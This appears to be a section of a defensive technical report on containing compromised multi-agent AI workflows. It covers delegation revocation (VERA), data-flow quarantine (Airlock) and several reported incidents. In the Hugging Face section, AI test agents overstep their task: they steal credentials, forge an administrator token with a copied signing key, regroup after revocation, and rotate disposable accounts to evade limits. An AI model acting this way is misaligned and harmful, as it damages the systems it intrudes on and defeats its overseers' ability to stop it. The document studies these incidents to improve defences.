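Withdrawing a delegation is harder when two orchestrators share a sub-agent. Suppose the company keeps one ledger reader running all day for both Maya's orchestrator and the audit team's. The ledger reader starts another agent to look up suppliers. Then an intruder takes over Maya's orchestrator.

```
login service → Maya's orchestrator → ledger reader → supplier lookup
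login service → audit orchestrator  → ledger reader
```

A simple system would revoke everything below the withdrawn edge, which would interrupt the audit. Under the rule that Liu and colleagues propose in *VERA*, an agent keeps its authority as long as one valid path still leads to it from a trusted starting point. For a delegation graph G and a withdrawn edge e, the agents that lose authority are

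```
lost(e) = reachable(G) − reachable(G without e)
```

The two approaches give these results:

| Edges withdrawn | VERA revokes | Revoking everything below would hit |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's orchestrator to ledger reader | Nobody | Ledger reader, supplier lookup |
| Login service to Maya's orchestrator | Maya's orchestrator | Maya's orchestrator, ledger reader, supplier lookup |
| Both edges into the ledger reader | Ledger reader, supplier lookup | Ledger reader, supplier lookup |

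Since the intruder controls the orchestrator, the company should withdraw the edge in the second row. If it withdrew only the edge in the first row, the orchestrator could still start other agents.

In the third row, withdrawing either edge alone revokes nobody, so software that calculates the two withdrawals separately and combines the results will wrongly revoke nobody. The correct method removes both edges before looking for surviving paths. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of withdrawn edges in random graphs, and calculating the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of them.

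The main test used 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another parent, VERA kept the agent working, while the simple method of revoking everything below the edge cut it off. Over 1,960 withdrawals, the simple method revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7%. A method that stopped at the boundary of one organisation did so in 49.0%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed that boundary.

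These comparisons treat VERA's own rule as correct, so they show how far the other methods depart from it, not whether it is the best policy. Liu and colleagues also constructed the workflows. Shared agents do seem common, though. Of 47 workflow graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications, 31 had a step with more than one parent. VERA is also fast enough for an emergency. With 2,000 agents, finding the affected ones took about two milliseconds, and verifying the signed proof took under half a second.

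The rule lets the ledger reader keep access when one parent is compromised, but this is safe only if the surviving path carries the same permission and the ledger reader stops using the token it got from Maya's orchestrator. The company therefore has to apply the rule to each permission separately. Otherwise, the ledger reader could keep payroll access that came only through the orchestrator because the audit team still lets it read supplier records. Zhu and Wang also require an explicit switch to the surviving authority, since a shared agent could otherwise keep using the withdrawn authority while appearing to use the valid one.

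The rule also doesn't cover what the compromised orchestrator sent to the ledger reader. If it sent malicious instructions, they remain in the ledger reader's conversation, and the ledger reader now follows them with the audit team's authority. The company should therefore end this instance and start a fresh one under the audit orchestrator. The surviving path still lets the audit resume after a short restart without anyone approving it again.

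VERA assumes that any one parent is enough to authorize an agent. If policy required both orchestrators to approve, the company would need a different rule, because losing either should end access. Liu and colleagues also leave delivery of the revocation to other systems, so VERA identifies which agents to revoke but doesn't speed up revocation.

### Following the bad data

To find the agents that a compromised one has influenced, a responder needs the information graph. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, use one to stop the affected work while the rest continues. Their system works in four steps:

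1. A small service on each machine passes on all messages and outside actions, and records which agent read what.
2. When an alert identifies a faulty output, a central controller finds every agent that read it, every agent that read *their* later output, and so on.
3. In the default mode, called full quarantine, the controller pauses all these agents and holds their pending actions.
4. In a more selective mode, it calculates the cheapest set of blocks that separates the faulty data from the actions that need protecting. It begins with a broad temporary hold, then releases the unnecessary parts once every machine has confirmed the blocks.

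Tracing is necessary because agents haven't yet requested most of the harmful actions when the alert arrives. In one test, a smart-home assistant read a corrupted schedule, and the alert came 15 seconds later. By then it had sent seven wrong lamp commands, and 13 more were still to come, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert. Across these runs and the other workflow tests, agents had issued only one of the 76 preventable actions before the alert, so emptying the queue would have stopped almost none of them.

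Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph. A run counted as clean if no faulty action took effect after the alert:

| Control | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier state | 18 of 18 | 16% |
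| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: selective mode | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent failed to contain the fault because other agents had already read its output. Restoring an earlier state worked cleanly, but LangGraph then reran the workflow and repeated 25 external actions, which in a finance department could mean paying an invoice twice.

The difference between Airlock's two modes in this test could be due to chance. The difference was much larger when faulty agents kept starting other agents. In that case, full quarantine preserved 54% of the healthy work, while the selective mode preserved all of it.

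Containment commands also take time to arrive. At the busiest site, one in a hundred took 2.3 seconds or more. The selective mode therefore counts a block only if it is expected to take effect before the action it is meant to stop. When Zhan and colleagues added a four-second delay, a version without this rule let a faulty action through in one of 12 runs.

The comparison gave every system a correct alert that identified the faulty output, which a real detector often can't provide. It also assumed that agents don't try to evade the recording service. The central controller is another weak point. Its records fell 52 to 91 seconds behind when a 63-agent workflow was spread over 63 sites, and only one of 22 overloaded runs was clean. Airlock correctly reported that it couldn't confirm containment in those runs.

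In Maya's workflow, Airlock would probably hold all three drafts, since it treats everything an agent received as used unless the agent declares otherwise. This is acceptable because Maya can check three drafts in a few minutes. But Airlock can't remove bad data that is already in an agent's memory. After the late alert, the smart-home assistant gave no correct answers under any of the controls, because the bad schedule was in its memory.

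### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, and the agents were looking for the test's solutions. VERA's rule would not have helped, because Hugging Face had given the agents no authority and so had no delegation edge to withdraw.

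Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in which agents carried out thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The agents collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company doesn't say how many false alarms the monitoring produces.

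Agents built on language models then analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models for this, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the log, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

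Hugging Face removed the intruders' access, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

The fuller timeline combines Hugging Face's account with the one in the technical report that OpenAI published later:

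| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity on its research network. On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the affected service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to exchange messages and reach outside systems |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents carry out the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
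| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace some credentials, and learns that it has already replaced two of them |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving that family of internal models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

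The match between the credentials on 20 July helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026) also reports this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on OpenAI's conference talk. A record of which credentials a company has revoked, and why, can therefore help identify an attacker as well as shut one out. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later report shows that the link to Hugging Face emerged four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

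According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company eventually recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Some of the evidence came from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine and that a more careful intruder might have deleted. Hugging Face retrieved these logs during its response and compared them with its own. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the test.

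The recovered actions average one every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives 7,677 for the busiest day, 11 July, or one every 11 seconds. At that pace, an agent could take about 27 more actions before a five-minute token expired, or about three if the token were revoked within 30 seconds. The agent may have acted faster in bursts, but the intrusion lasted four and a half days, so finding it sooner would have helped far more than revoking tokens faster.

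OpenAI's situation was closer to that of Maya's company, because OpenAI had started the agents and given them their tasks and some of their credentials. Many workloads shared one credential for the affected service, which made it hard to cut off one agent without the others. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads after the outage in early July. Revoking credentials on 5 July didn't end the misuse, because new agents began similar tasks two days later and found another route. Zhan and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents were on the new message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

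The agents had also copied a key that the service used to sign tokens, and they used it to create their own administrator token. Revoking individual tokens doesn't keep an intruder out while the intruder can sign new ones, so containment has to include replacing the signing key. If an intruder ever obtains the signing key for the login service at Maya's company, every delegation chain logged from then on will be doubtful.

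SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew from the early accounts the familiar advice to give programs few permissions, keep credentials short-lived, and watch for machine identities that behave like a very fast human. This advice also applies to delegated agents. Hugging Face's experience with commercial models is relevant too, because an investigator at Maya's company would also have to give a model an attacker's text and should test in advance whether the model will accept it.

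### Valid logins and disposable accounts

Two more cases of intruding agents show the limits of watching one identity at a time. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a reported breach that Spain's data protection agency was investigating in September 2026, in which an AI agent allegedly logged in successfully, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. If the report is right, the login would have looked normal, and a monitor would have had to detect the intrusion from what the account did next.

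In December, the AI company Perplexity described an unsuccessful attack. The attacking agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, switching to a new account whenever it reached the old one's limit. It used more than 40 accounts, none of which showed the full extent of the activity, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), which relies on Perplexity's description. Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the attack on 2 November, at least five days after the agent's operator had created the first accounts.

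At its peak, the agent sent over 200 requests a second, so a revocation that took 30 seconds would have let through about 6,000 more. Blocking one account would also have done little, because the agent already had a way to replace it. A responder has to find what the accounts have in common, such as when they were created and which addresses they try, and block the whole group. Perplexity's secrets stayed safe because its systems rejected the harmful requests no matter which account sent them.
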